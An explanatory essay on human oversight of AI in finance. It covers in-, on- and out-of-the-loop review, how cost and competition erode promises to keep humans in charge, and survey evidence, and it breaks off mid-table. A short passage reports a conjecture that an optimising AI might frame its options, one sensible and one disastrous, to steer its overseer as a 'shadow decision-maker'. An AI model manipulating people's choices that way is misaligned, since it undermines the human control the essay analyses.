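# Human oversight of AI in finance under cost and competitive pressure

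## What is human oversight of an AI system in finance?

Human oversight of an AI system in finance means that people can check and correct the system's output, and stop the system if necessary. Banks, insurers, trading firms and their regulators use AI to score borrowers, spot fraud, handle insurance claims, trade, answer customers and summarise documents. Some of these systems are statistical models that find patterns in past loans. Others are agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

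Oversight was simpler when the machine only supplied a number and a person used it to make a decision. In *AI and financial stability*, a lecture for banking supervisors, Daníelsson (2025) treats AI as an algorithm that performs tasks people usually do, and separates it from traditional statistics because it also gives recommendations and makes decisions. Daníelsson is an economist at the London School of Economics, and much of the debate about oversight in finance responds to his arguments.

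How much oversight matters depends on the task. A core task is one on which a financial institution's soundness or mandate depends (a mandate is the job the law gives a public body such as a central bank). Deciding whether to make a loan is a core task, because a bank that lends to too many people who cannot repay will eventually fail. So is managing a bank's liquidity, which means holding enough cash and assets it can sell quickly to meet withdrawals and payments as they fall due. A bank with good loans can collapse within days if it gets this wrong. Supervising banks is a core task for a financial authority, whose officials read a bank's reports, judge whether it is taking more risk than it can bear, and order changes. Summarising a meeting is not a core task, though a bad summary that reaches a credit committee can still affect a core decision.

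### One loan, three arrangements

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £40,000 to buy a second oven.

With a *human in the loop*, AI assists or proposes and a person makes each decision. For example, when a bakery applies for a loan, the bank's software reads its accounts, estimates the chance of default, and recommends refusal. Before the bank replies to the bakery, a loan officer reviews the file, sees that the software has counted a one-off repair bill as a regular cost, and approves the loan.

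With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. The software now refuses the bakery's loan on its own, and the officer sees a stream of such decisions on a screen, perhaps with the doubtful ones at the top. If the officer is inattentive, the refusal stands, whereas with a human in the loop the loan would be delayed. If the software misreads the repair bill with high confidence, the bakery's file may never come near the top of the screen.

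With a *human out of the loop*, an AI system acts without anyone watching in time to intervene. It might refuse a loan in seconds, and a manager may later read the monthly totals. Whether a review comes in time depends on the decision. An officer who checks the file the next morning can still reverse a refusal, but is too late to stop a loan that the software has already paid out.

At the end of 2025, Daníelsson judged that humans in many areas of finance were still largely in the loop and moving toward being on the loop.

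Other lists are longer. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, put out a consultation text in June 2026, and the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) has six common forms of oversight. Two of them are human in the loop and human on the loop. The remaining four can accompany almost any arrangement:

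- "Human-in-command": people decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits. The FSB has agentic AI in mind here.
- "Kill switch": people can halt the AI, or hand its work back to staff by degrees.
- "AI-in-the-loop": a second layer of AI raises alerts and people respond to them.
- "Contestability": the customer can appeal to a human, for example against the refusal of a loan.

An appeal would help the bakery, but appeals would not catch loans that the bank should have refused, because those borrowers have no reason to complain.

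A single system can also switch between arrangements. The FSB's draft suggests human approval, or approval by two people, when an AI agent makes transactions above a certain value. In the final guidance, published in October, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. A bank that followed this could let the AI grant small loans alone and send the bakery's application to an officer. Setting the trigger is then itself a decision about oversight, usually made by someone other than the loan officer.

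### Who oversees, and what they can see

Several people besides that loan officer oversee the AI system. Those further from the loan file can generally change more about the system but see less of each case.

The case reviewer, here the loan officer, sees one application in full. The reviewer can study the accounts, call the owner, and override the AI, which means replacing its decision. But the reviewer can't see the ten thousand other files in which the software may be making the same mistake about repair bills, and normally can't change the software.

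Those ten thousand files are the responsibility of the second line, the risk and compliance staff who check the business units that take the risks. (In banks' three lines of defence, the business units are the first and internal audit is the third.) Second-line staff can compare default rates with the model's forecasts, look for customer groups that it refuses unusually often, and press for limits on its use or for its withdrawal. The FSB advises firms to have live systems monitored by staff who did not design them. It also describes a bank that postponed the rollout of a machine learning model and kept its older one after tests found serious adverse outcomes, a decision that no reviewer of single files could have made. But the second line mostly works from aggregates, in which a rare or new mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

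The board and senior management see summaries of summaries. They decide whether the bank uses AI for lending at all, how much risk it accepts, and how many people it pays to check the system. They are also held responsible when it fails. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020) describes how European and British rules assign responsibility to boards, to the heads of risk, compliance and audit, and to named senior managers, and it proposes extending those duties to AI. The paper calls this "putting the human in the loop", but it uses the phrase differently, for a person who is responsible for the system and may never look at a single loan. It acknowledges as a weakness that executives can do little more than choose an AI system as well as their abilities allow.

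The last overseer is the outside supervisor, an official at a financial authority. Supervisors can demand data, impose penalties, and restrict or forbid the use of a system, but they mostly see what the bank reports. Zetzsche and colleagues argue that AI widens this gap in knowledge between supervisors and banks, and that testing a system in a regulatory sandbox (a controlled trial supervised by the authority) does not examine how it performs under real conditions. Supervisors may narrow the gap by using AI themselves, but firms have AI too. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics says the authorities face a dilemma because the technology that helps them do their job also helps market participants find loopholes faster than human overseers can respond.

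If the supervisor uses AI to reach a ruling on a bank, somebody has to oversee that use of AI as well. Today a bank that disagrees with a ruling can go to court, where the official must explain the reasoning behind it. An AI system may be unable to give such an explanation (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023).

### Advice and decision

Cautious institutions often promise that their AI only gives advice. Danielsson and his co-author Andreas Uthemann, an economist at the Bank of Canada, doubt that this can last. Their argument is about financial authorities, but it also applies to firms. People review the AI's advice, find it right many times, and stop looking for advice elsewhere. Eventually the AI is the only adviser left, and there may be no alternative to accepting its advice. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the AI is then in effect the decision-maker, even if the institution's policy says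 it only advises.

Suppose a bank's treasurer, who manages its cash, gets a liquidity forecast from an AI system every morning. One Tuesday it predicts £2 billion of withdrawals by Friday, and the system offers two options, selling bonds today at a small loss or waiting and perhaps running out of money. The treasurer has full authority to wait. But the bank long ago disbanded the team that made its own forecasts, so the treasurer has no particular reason to doubt the number, and waiting would mean risking the bank on a hunch. Almost anyone would sell. The treasurer legally made the decision, but in practice the system determined it through its forecast and its choice of which two options to show.

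Danielsson and Uthemann add that an AI system built to optimise might present its options this way, one sensible and one disastrous, to keep its operator from choosing badly. Their later column, *Taking advantage of AI*, uses the term "shadow decision-maker" for this. Whether an AI would do this is conjecture, but the argument requires only that the treasurer has one source of analysis.

Human advisers have always had this kind of hold over busy ministers and chief executives, and Danielsson and Uthemann note that they also arrange the options to suit their own view. But a minister can usually ask somebody else. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend roughly the same remedy to the authorities, who would run systems from several vendors, trained on different data, and require an estimate of how accurate each system's advice is likely to be. The loan officer and the treasurer have the same formal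 power to say no, but only the loan officer, who can ring the bakery, has a second source.

### Substantive and nominal oversight

So the formal arrangement does not determine how much a person contributes. Oversight is substantive when the people doing it can notice a wrong decision and change it, and do so often enough to matter. It is nominal when it exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. The FSB makes much the same distinction when it asks for oversight by people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, rather than box-ticking.

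Human oversight can be nominal or substantive at any position on the loop. An officer who clears two hundred loan files a day by clicking "accept" is in the loop, but the oversight is nominal. A colleague on the loop who notices at ten in the morning that refusals have doubled, and has the model switched off by noon, is exercising substantive oversight even without reading any file in full.

Override counts alone make it hard to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything without checking. The FSB suggests looking into cases where people approve everything an AI agent recommends, but if the AI is wrong in one file out of a thousand, even a flawless reviewer will override it only once in a thousand files, which is almost the same as never. To tell the two reviewers apart, the bank has to know how many of the AI's decisions were wrong. With loans, it may learn this years later,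 when borrowers default, or never, because an applicant it refused had no chance to repay.

### One bank and the whole system

Financial authorities do two jobs, and AI is much better suited to one than the other. *Microprudential* regulation is the day-to-day supervision of individual firms, covering risk management, treatment of customers, and fraud. *Macroprudential* regulation protects the financial system as a whole by making crises less likely and dealing with them when they occur. Danielsson and Uthemann compare tasks by six criteria, four of which appear here.

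| Task | Data to learn from | How far the rules can change | Objectives | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Clear | Small |
| Risk management in single firms, routine forecasting | Ample | Very little | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Fully | Complex | Severe |
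| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Fully | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

Better record-keeping cannot fix the shortage of data toward the bottom of the table. A typical OECD country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details from earlier ones. Before 2008, hardly anyone knew to watch data on subprime mortgages inside structured credit products. The goals are also hard to specify in advance. What it takes to "prevent the failure of large banks" on a given weekend depends on facts and political interests that only become clear at the time. Daníelsson and Uthemann acknowledge that humans struggle with these problems too, so the table is not evidence that people do these tasks well. It does suggest that an AI system's good record on the tasks in the top rows is little evidence of how it would perform on those in the bottom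 rows. Daníelsson uses the term "wrong-way risk" for the problem that AI is least reliable when most depends on it.

Liquidity management belongs in both halves of the table. Danielsson and Uthemann say that a bank maximises profit on perhaps 999 days out of a thousand and tries to survive on the remaining day. An AI system that has managed a bank's cash well for three years has earned its reputation almost entirely on ordinary days. On the exceptional day, the treasurer may approve a bond sale that is right for the bank but pushes prices down for every other bank holding the same bonds. The case reviewer, the second line and the board could all do their jobs properly and still let that sale through, because each is responsible for a single institution. Only the authority is responsible for monitoring the combined effect of such decisions.

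All of these roles depend on institutions keeping people in them, and Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) call the usual promise to do so "not credible" in a competitive industry. Can financial institutions refuse to hand core tasks to AI while it saves money and their rivals use it? If they cannot, what can the remaining humans do?

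## Why might cost and competition defeat a promise to limit AI?

Danielsson thinks most institutions cannot limit their use of AI for long. The argument starts with a bank giving AI a simple, repetitive job, such as pulling figures out of company accounts. The AI does it well and costs very little, so staff who used to check every figure check fewer, and somebody suggests a slightly harder job. After this happens enough times, the AI is doing work that the bank's leaders once said they would keep for people, and the bank would struggle to run without it.

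*AI and stability*, a 2025 column by Danielsson, warns of an "AI version of the Peter principle". Under the original principle, from a 1969 satire on management, organisations promote people for doing their current job well until they reach a job they do badly, and then leave them there. Because each promotion is based on performance in the previous job, it can be a mistake. With people, the mistake usually shows within months, but with an AI system that manages a bank's cash, it can stay hidden for years.

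Daníelsson argues that by that stage AI has become essential, whatever senior people want, and that two common promises are no longer credible: "We would never use AI for this function" and "We will always have humans in the loop". This argument depends on AI continuing to deliver significant savings. In the December 2025 lecture, Daníelsson kept that condition but softened the claim to "usually not credible".

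In economics, a promise is credible if the person who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes to act. A chief executive can therefore sincerely make a promise that is not credible.

The argument has become stronger over the years. In 2020 Danielsson, Uthemann and their colleague Robert Macrae imagined a "Bank of England Bot" (BoB) in *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, published on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy. They thought that institutional inertia was holding such a system back and that the savings would overcome most objections. A year later Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, wrote that trust "creeps upon us" and that the high price of human expertise adds to the temptation. But they still advised institutions to scrutinise AI heavily in critical roles and reject it where serious problems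 arise. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, no longer showed that confidence in refusal and suspected that a policy of keeping AI to basic advice was "wishful thinking". Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, added pressure from rivals to the argument and stated it without hedging. The most recent version, Danielsson's (2026) lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, contains neither the Peter principle nor the phrase "not credible". It still includes the growth of trust in normal times, and it is blunter about money than the earlier texts.

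The evidence for the trust step is mostly analogy. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann point out that people now let computers land their aircraft and control surgical robots, though they would once have balked at the idea. But airliners still carry two pilots because aviation regulators require it. Trust explains why nobody objects to removing a reviewer, but not why anyone would remove one. Daníelsson's texts contain three possible explanations: cost within a single firm, competition between firms, and gradual adoption that no leader ever approves. Each can operate separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

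### Cost inside one bank

Danielsson makes the point about cost in words, and a small calculation makes it sharper. A bank gains from having someone review a case only if

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the review.

The detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer catches.

When the software wrongly refuses a business like the bakery whose repair bill it misread, the bank loses the profit on a good loan, say £500. The bakery loses the oven and the sales it would have brought, say another £1,000, so society loses £1,500 in total. If the software gets one case in a hundred wrong and an officer who reads the file catches 60% of the mistakes, a review is worth 1% × 60% × £500 = £3 to the bank. The same review is worth £9 to society, which also counts the bakery's loss. If the officer's time costs £4, the bank is better off skipping the review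 even though society would benefit from it.

| AI's error rate | Worth of a review to the bank | Worth of a review to society | Result when a review costs £4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £6.00 | £18.00 | The bank reviews every case |
| 1% | £3.00 | £9.00 | The bank stops, though review is worth having |
| 0.2% | £0.60 | £1.80 | Reviewing every case pays nobody |

If a bank stops reviewing 100,000 applications with a 1% error rate, it saves £400,000 in officers' time and loses £300,000 on mistakes they would have caught. Its customers lose another £600,000. With these figures, the bank stops reviewing once the error rate falls below about 1.3%, although review remains worthwhile for society until the rate falls to about 0.4%.

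A better model can therefore leave customers worse off. At a 2% error rate, the bank reviews everything, the officers miss 40% of the mistakes, and 0.8% of applicants get a wrong answer that nobody corrects. When the vendor halves the error rate to 1%, the bank ends review, and that share rises to 1%.

In the bottom row of the table, where the error rate is 0.2%, a promise to review every case is a bad one, because each review costs £4 and saves only £1.80. Reviewing some cases may still pay. If the bank can identify a tenth of its files that contains three-quarters of the errors, the error rate in that tenth is 1.5%, and a review there is worth £4.50 even to the bank. These figures assume that officers catch 60% of errors. If they catch only 20%, a review at a 1% error rate is worth £3 to society, so it no longer pays for anybody.

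In banking, the loss to society can be far more than three times the firm's own loss. A failed bank's shareholders lose only what they invested. Danielsson and Uthemann note that governments explicitly or implicitly guarantee part of the risk that banks take, and that the worst crises cost several trillion dollars.

A bank that fears its own failure may still undervalue human review, because it estimates the AI's error rate from experience. After three quiet years, the liquidity system may have no serious errors on record. On paper, having the treasurer review a £2 billion bond sale is then worth nothing, however large the loss would be, even though one might expect the bank to pay far more than £4 for it.

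### Competition between two banks

Even a monopoly could do the sums above and drop its reviewers. Competition can also make banks drop a review that they would all prefer to keep.

Suppose two banks lend to small businesses, and each decides whether to keep human review of its AI's decisions. The numbers are yearly profits in millions of pounds.

| | Bank B keeps review | Bank B drops review |
|---|---|---|
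| **Bank A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **Bank A drops review** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If only one of two rival banks drops human review of AI lending decisions, it cuts its costs, offers cheaper and faster loans, and takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers, the savings go into lower prices, and both make more bad loans than before.

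Bank A doesn't know what Bank B will do, but it earns more by dropping review either way. If B keeps review, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. B reasons the same way, so both drop review and earn 8 each, when they could each have earned 10 by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A's chief executive might sincerely and publicly promise that a human will always make the final decision. If B doesn't believe the promise, nothing changes. If B believes it, B will drop review, because doing so earns 13 million instead of 10 million. A's chief executive can then keep the promise and earn 6 million, or break it and earn 8 million. The board will notice the missing 2 million, and so will the chief executive, since, as Danielsson observes, the people who run a firm that shuns AI earn lower pay as well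 as lower profits. Even if this chief executive keeps the promise, a successor who never made it will face the same payoffs.

The Systemic Risk Centre warns that banks that do not follow their rivals in deploying AI risk lost market share and "even failure". In the most competitive markets, Danielsson and Uthemann expect that "those who take humans out-of-the-loop gain the upper hand". They argue for this advantage but do not measure it. Its size matters because there would be no dilemma if the only firm to drop review earned 9 instead of 13.

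Economists would also object that banks compete year after year, and that repeated competition can sustain cooperation. Bank A could keep human review for as long as Bank B does and drop it for good if B ever stops. B would then gain £3 million once by defecting and lose £2 million in every later year. Cooperation holds if each bank values a pound of next year's profit at 60 pence or more today, and most banks value it much more highly than that. In theory, then, two long-lived rivals could keep their reviewers without any law.

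This rescue works only if A can see what B is doing. B can keep its officers, give each of them two hundred files a day, and collect nearly all of the savings while its oversight looks unchanged from outside. New entrants weaken the arrangement further, because an online bank that never hired loan officers has nobody to dismiss and no understanding with the older banks to break. Danielsson and Uthemann expect such newcomers and the very largest banks to gain most from AI, while middle-sized banks struggle with old systems and with staff used to working without it. The middle-sized bank is therefore the most likely to earn 6 in the table.

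### Adoption that nobody approves

Cost and competition both assume that somebody decides to remove the human. Danielsson and Uthemann also describe adoption "by stealth", in which nobody does.

A hypothetical bank's board resolves never to use AI for credit decisions. In January an analyst starts pasting company accounts into a chatbot for a summary. By June the chatbot is drafting the first page of the credit memo, and by the following spring it drafts the whole memo, including the recommendation, which the analyst edits. When an experienced colleague retires, the team copes without a replacement because the memos now take an hour instead of a day. The resolution still stands, and no one has technically broken it, because a person signs every memo. But it no longer has any effect, and the change was so gradual that no one could say in which month that happened.

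In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, Danielsson reported in July 2023 that junior central bankers were already using ChatGPT for policy work. Danielsson expected AI to work alongside staff at first, without reducing their numbers, and to replace some of them later, once managers valued its decisions and the savings. Leaders who had declared certain jobs off limits might be "the last to know", and would face a fait accompli. Apolitical, a network for public servants, also describes civil servants across governments using generative AI without formal oversight to manage growing workloads.

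Employees who secretly use AI to finish work faster get home earlier, so unauthorised use can happen without competition or a cost-cutting plan. It can defeat a promise to limit AI at a monopoly or a ministry as easily as at a bank. A ban may even make the problem worse by giving people a reason to hide what they use. Daníelsson considers unauthorised use impossible to prevent entirely and recommends rules for managing it rather than bans alone.

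Returning work to people is harder than gradually handing it to AI. Automation can eliminate many of the junior risk and operations jobs in which people learn to spot mistakes, so after some years the bank may have few people left who could do the work. In their 2020 column about BoB, Daníelsson and his co-authors predicted that a good record would weaken the case for backup arrangements, until switching the system off would endanger whatever depended on it. They added that the people who would have to take over may become unable to understand an AI system's picture of the financial system.

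But AI use also spreads unnoticed partly because managers don't check for it. A bank that records which systems its staff use, and for what, has a fair chance of noticing the spread by June. Danielsson wants supervisors to collect this information from each division of a bank, which would make little sense if adoption were always impossible to detect.

### Supervisors and the pressure to follow

Supervisors do not compete for customers, but Danielsson has argued that they have no choice about AI, at first about using it themselves and later about accepting banks' use of it. In late 2023, Danielsson wrote in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* that the authorities "have no choice" but to use AI more, because private firms were adopting it quickly and the authorities had to keep up to remain effective. Even a policy of keeping AI away from high-level decisions would probably fail,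 because there might be no feasible alternative. In a 2025 column, *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson argued that banks that deploy AI force their competitors to follow, which leaves supervisors "no choice but to go along" with what the banks are doing.

In the August 2026 slides, Danielsson is more careful about supervisors' own use of AI. The slides describe lower profits and pay at firms that shun AI, but add that "no equivalent pressure bears on a supervisor". Old habits, procurement rules and public-sector restrictions hold the authorities back even where AI would cut their costs and improve their work.

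S&P Global surveyed 174 private institutions and 148 supervisors between December 2025 and March 2026, and it also reports a gap in adoption between the two groups.

So "no choice" was advice about what supervisors must do to stay effective, but a poor forecast of what they would do. A bank that falls behind loses money, whereas officials at a supervisor that falls behind keep the same salaries, and the public may not find out that they are doing their job badly until the next crisis. This weaker penalty makes a supervisor's promise to keep people in charge easier to believe than a bank's. Danielsson is not reassured, because the people who remain spend their time analysing reports that the banks' AI systems wrote.

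The claim that supervisors must go along with the banks is another matter, and the 2026 slides do not withdraw it.

### What the argument assumes

Danielsson explicitly assumes that the savings are real. If AI vendors raise their prices, or if correcting mistakes costs more than the staff did, banks will keep people even without a promise. How hard a promise is to keep also depends on how much money the bank gives up by keeping it. Suppose a loan application costs £60 to handle by hand, £5 with AI and a reviewer, and £1 with AI alone. A bank that refuses AI altogether gives up £59 a case, and few banks would keep a promise at that price. A bank that uses AI and keeps the reviewer gives up only £4. "Never for this function" is therefore much harder to honour than "always a human in the loop", although Danielsson treats them alike. However, once every bank has moved from £60 to £5, the reviewer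 accounts for four-fifths of the remaining cost and becomes the obvious thing to cut.

The cost mechanism also depends on losses falling on someone else. If the bank had to compensate the bakery in full, it would bear the whole £1,500 loss and, at a 1% error rate, would keep the £4 review out of self-interest. At a 0.2% error rate, it would still stop the review, and would be right to do so.

The two-bank game assumes that borrowers care about price and speed, not who reads their file. Suppose instead that enough of them prefer a human lender to cut the profit of a bank that drops review on its own from 13 to 9. If B keeps review, A now earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. Each bank does best by matching the other, so a chief executive's sincere promise can change the outcome, because a rival who believes it has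 good reason to keep review as well. But customers, like rivals, can rarely tell a careful reviewer from one who just clicks "accept".

The argument's last assumption is that no binding rule stops a bank from dropping review. An enforceable rule for both banks would leave them with 10 each, which is more than they earn by racing each other, so they might welcome it. The Systemic Risk Centre maintains that the authorities can do "little, or nothing" to slow the move to autonomous AI. This is the least persuasive step in the argument, because banks operate under licence and the authorities already forbid them many profitable activities. The authorities may well lack the staff and technology to check whether a bank obeys, but money and effort can reduce that enforcement problem.

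### The case that AI is one more technology

Danielsson's opponents hold that AI is the latest of many innovations that changed financial services without changing the underlying financial system, and that existing governance can handle it. The best argument for this view starts from the two-bank game.

Banks could save money by dropping almost any control. A second signature on large payments costs money every day and stops a fraud once in several years. A bank that held no capital against its loans could undercut every rival that did. These safeguards face the same commercial pressure as the £4 review, but they have survived for decades because the law requires them and supervisors check. The game models a voluntary promise, so it can't show that a legal requirement would fail too.

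Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that firms must already validate trading algorithms and obtain approval for risk models, and that regulators already oversee cloud use and outsourcing. A contribution to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) argues for applying the present rules properly rather than adding another layer of AI law for finance for now, and states that "scaling AI means scaling evidence, controls, and accountability." This view is compatible with taking overreliance seriously. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) count "overreliance and excessive trust" among five features of AI that could amplify financial risk, and they propose a mix of competition policy, consumer protection and adjustments to prudential rules. Removing the human is also sometimes correct. Card issuers have let scoring models approve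 routine applications for decades, and few people would pay for an officer to read each one.

Danielsson replies that AI makes decisions, whereas earlier technologies informed them, and that fines and lost bonuses don't deter an algorithm. The point about fines is weak because the law can punish the algorithm's owner, just as lift safety law works by punishing the lift's owner.

Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist who also thinks that agentic AI differs in kind from earlier innovations, offers a better reply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that people may be unable to translate an AI system's decision rule into any concepts they have, and so cannot fully audit it. One of his examples is a trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates. It may in effect have learned always to hold long-dated bonds, because that was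 profitable throughout its training. The usual validation would not catch this, since the system would pass every test on past data and then fail when rates rose. Brunnermeier still expects the benefits of AI to outweigh its risks, and insists that institutions remain accountable for the opaque systems they deploy.

The record of model governance partly supports both sides. Danielsson and Uthemann recall that before 2008, the capital reported by banks that later failed gave no sign of trouble. Regulators have since moved away from banks' internal models and toward simple buffers. Governance did eventually adapt to those models, but only after a financial crisis.

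The two views also lead to different predictions. If Danielsson is right, human review should decline first where errors cost the firm little and no rule requires it, and public promises should have little effect on how fast it declines. If his opponents are right, people should keep reviewing decisions wherever a rule requires it, and their reviews should still change some of those decisions.

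## Have firms and authorities been able to hold back?

If Danielsson's argument is right, limits on AI will break down where the savings are large and rivals use it, but hold elsewhere. Wider use of AI does not by itself support the argument, since almost everyone in the debate expects it. A limit tests the argument only if keeping it means giving something up. A bank that keeps AI away from a job that AI does badly gives up nothing, so its restraint doesn't show what it will do once the AI improves.

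### Where AI decides and where it assists

The newest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series. The Bank ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between rounds. It also reports that, of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents, 80% had deployed them and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

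| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2% in the bottom row is about two firms. The 46% that already let AI agents act within predefined rules somewhere in the business matter more for oversight. These agents do not normally wait for someone to approve each action, so a person is on the loop at best, and much of the protection depends on whoever wrote the rules.

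Firms mostly use agents for work far from their core tasks. Coding and office productivity agents are the most common. 16% of firms use agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. For executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the figure is no higher than 9%, even including plans for the coming year. British firms seem fairly willing to let an agent talk to a customer and much less willing to let it commit the firm's money. Danielsson would expect this because a clumsy reply costs a firm little and a wrong payment can cost it a great deal. His opponents would expect it too, because firms already have their strictest controls on payments and trades.

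The FSB describes a similar pattern worldwide in its June draft. Banks are quickly adopting AI for document processing, fraud detection and internal controls, but are "more cautious" about core financial decisions in the front office, the part of a bank that deals with customers and markets. The FSB attributes this caution to heightened risk and the difficulty of explaining what the AI does. Insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing rule-based systems with AI in claims and underwriting, at different speeds in different countries. Large trading firms adopted machine learning early, but the FSB sees little evidence that anyone uses generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, for fully autonomous trading.

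The same draft describes an important exception, in which several banks use AI models to approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits. Granting credit is a core task, so the size of a decision seems to matter more than whether it is core. An officer's time costs about the same for a £500 credit limit as for the bakery's £40,000 oven, but the loss the officer might prevent is far smaller. In the FSB's small-business lending example, AI prepares the proposal, which human approvers still use as reference material. Cost can explain this difference even without competition.

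It is harder to say whether autonomy has grown. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the 2024 survey that 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decisions and that a further 55% involved some automated decision-making, mostly in functions with little impact. The 2% figure from 2026 is a share of firms rather than use cases, so comparing the two doesn't show a trend.

The 2026 survey also gives some reason to doubt that firms would notice if their limits on AI weakened. Of the firms that completed it, 94% have firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report on the survey,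 only 24% of firms say they understand these outside systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances. These conditions favor the unapproved adoption that Danielsson and Uthemann describe.

### What AI saves

There is less public evidence for the savings Danielsson assumes than one would expect given how much firms are spending. Most of the FSB's numbers come from the institutions' own case studies, and successful projects are more likely to be included.

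Reported cases show very large gains in speed. At a medium-sized regional bank, AI cut the time to produce a preliminary credit proposal for a small business from more than a day to 15 minutes. An international insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Staff used to answer in one to three business days, and AI now drafts each assessment in roughly 45 seconds. Public bodies report similar results. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, who wrote up the S&P Global survey of firms and supervisors, interviewed a central bank where an AI agent cut a risk review of supervised firms from a week to less than a day.

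However, these are mostly turnaround times, not hours of paid work. A request that took a day may have spent most of that day waiting. Faster turnaround helps a firm win customers, but it isn't a measure of how much the firm saves on salaries, and none of these cases reports a cut in staff. The FSB mentions "significant cost savings in some cases" from AI coding tools, without giving amounts. At one global bank, AI halved the time corporate relationship managers needed to prepare for meetings, and the managers then held about three times as many conversations with clients. The bank used the time saved to do more business with the same staff, which could put as much pressure on a rival as a lower price would.

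A person still checks the AI's work at the insurer, and probably should at the regional bank, where the system extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy. But the insurer's AI produces a draft in 45 seconds, so nearly all the remaining time is spent by the underwriter reading it, and the insurer's next efficiency review will presumably start with that step.

The FSB warns that a firm that does not adopt AI may be less able to monitor and manage risks such as fraud. Its best example is a large international bank that spent three months building an agent that watches for new scams and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period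 in 2025. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the FSB's warning as a more balanced perspective (GFMA, 2026).

The warning is sound for fraud, where criminals also use AI. It supports using the agent, but not dismissing the analysts who approve its rules. People inside a bank who want to lift some other limit may still use the warning to argue their case.

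### Four firms that keep AI from deciding trades

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, 凤凰网 reported on 13 November 2026. All four compete in the kind of market where Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms that remove people to gain an advantage. If the four keep this limit, it will be strong evidence against that prediction.

It is too early to count the four firms' limit as evidence that firms can hold back. A promise to keep people in charge is first seriously tested when a competitor drops its own limit and visibly profits. Fewer than one in ten of the British firms surveyed expect their agents to execute trades in the coming year, so the four firms probably give up little by waiting. The limit also covers less than it may seem to, because trading firms have let algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second for many years, and the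 FSB counts algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI. The four firms' policy presumably concerns newer systems that assess for themselves what to buy.

Stronger evidence would be a public promise from several years ago, made by an institution that then came under pressure to break it. Few promises about generative AI can be that old, because most firms barely used it before 2023. But financial firms have had to choose between people and machines before, and the outcome of one such case, in London, is known.

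### How London lost the Bund

The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened in 1982. Its traders shouted their orders in pits on a trading floor, a method called open outcry. In September 1988 the exchange launched a future on the Bund, the German government's long-term bond. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date, and banks use Bund futures to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. The Bund future became LIFFE's biggest contract in less than a year.

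Seventeen German banks then founded a rival in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which traded only on screens. In November 1990 it launched an almost identical Bund contract. Cantillon and Yin (2007), in *How and When Do Markets Tip?*, reconstructed the contest from both exchanges' records. DTB started badly because traders prefer a busy market, where a large order moves the price less, and the busy market was London. DTB's share rose to almost 20% only after leading German banks agreed to support trading there, and it stayed at about 30% from 1992 to 1996. The Independent reported what happened next, month by month.

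| Date | LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | A little over 80% | Cantillon and Yin |
| 1992 to 1996 | About 70% | Cantillon and Yin |
| End of 1997 | About 50% | Cantillon and Yin |
| Early 1998 | 39% | The Independent |
| April 1998 | 19% | The Independent |
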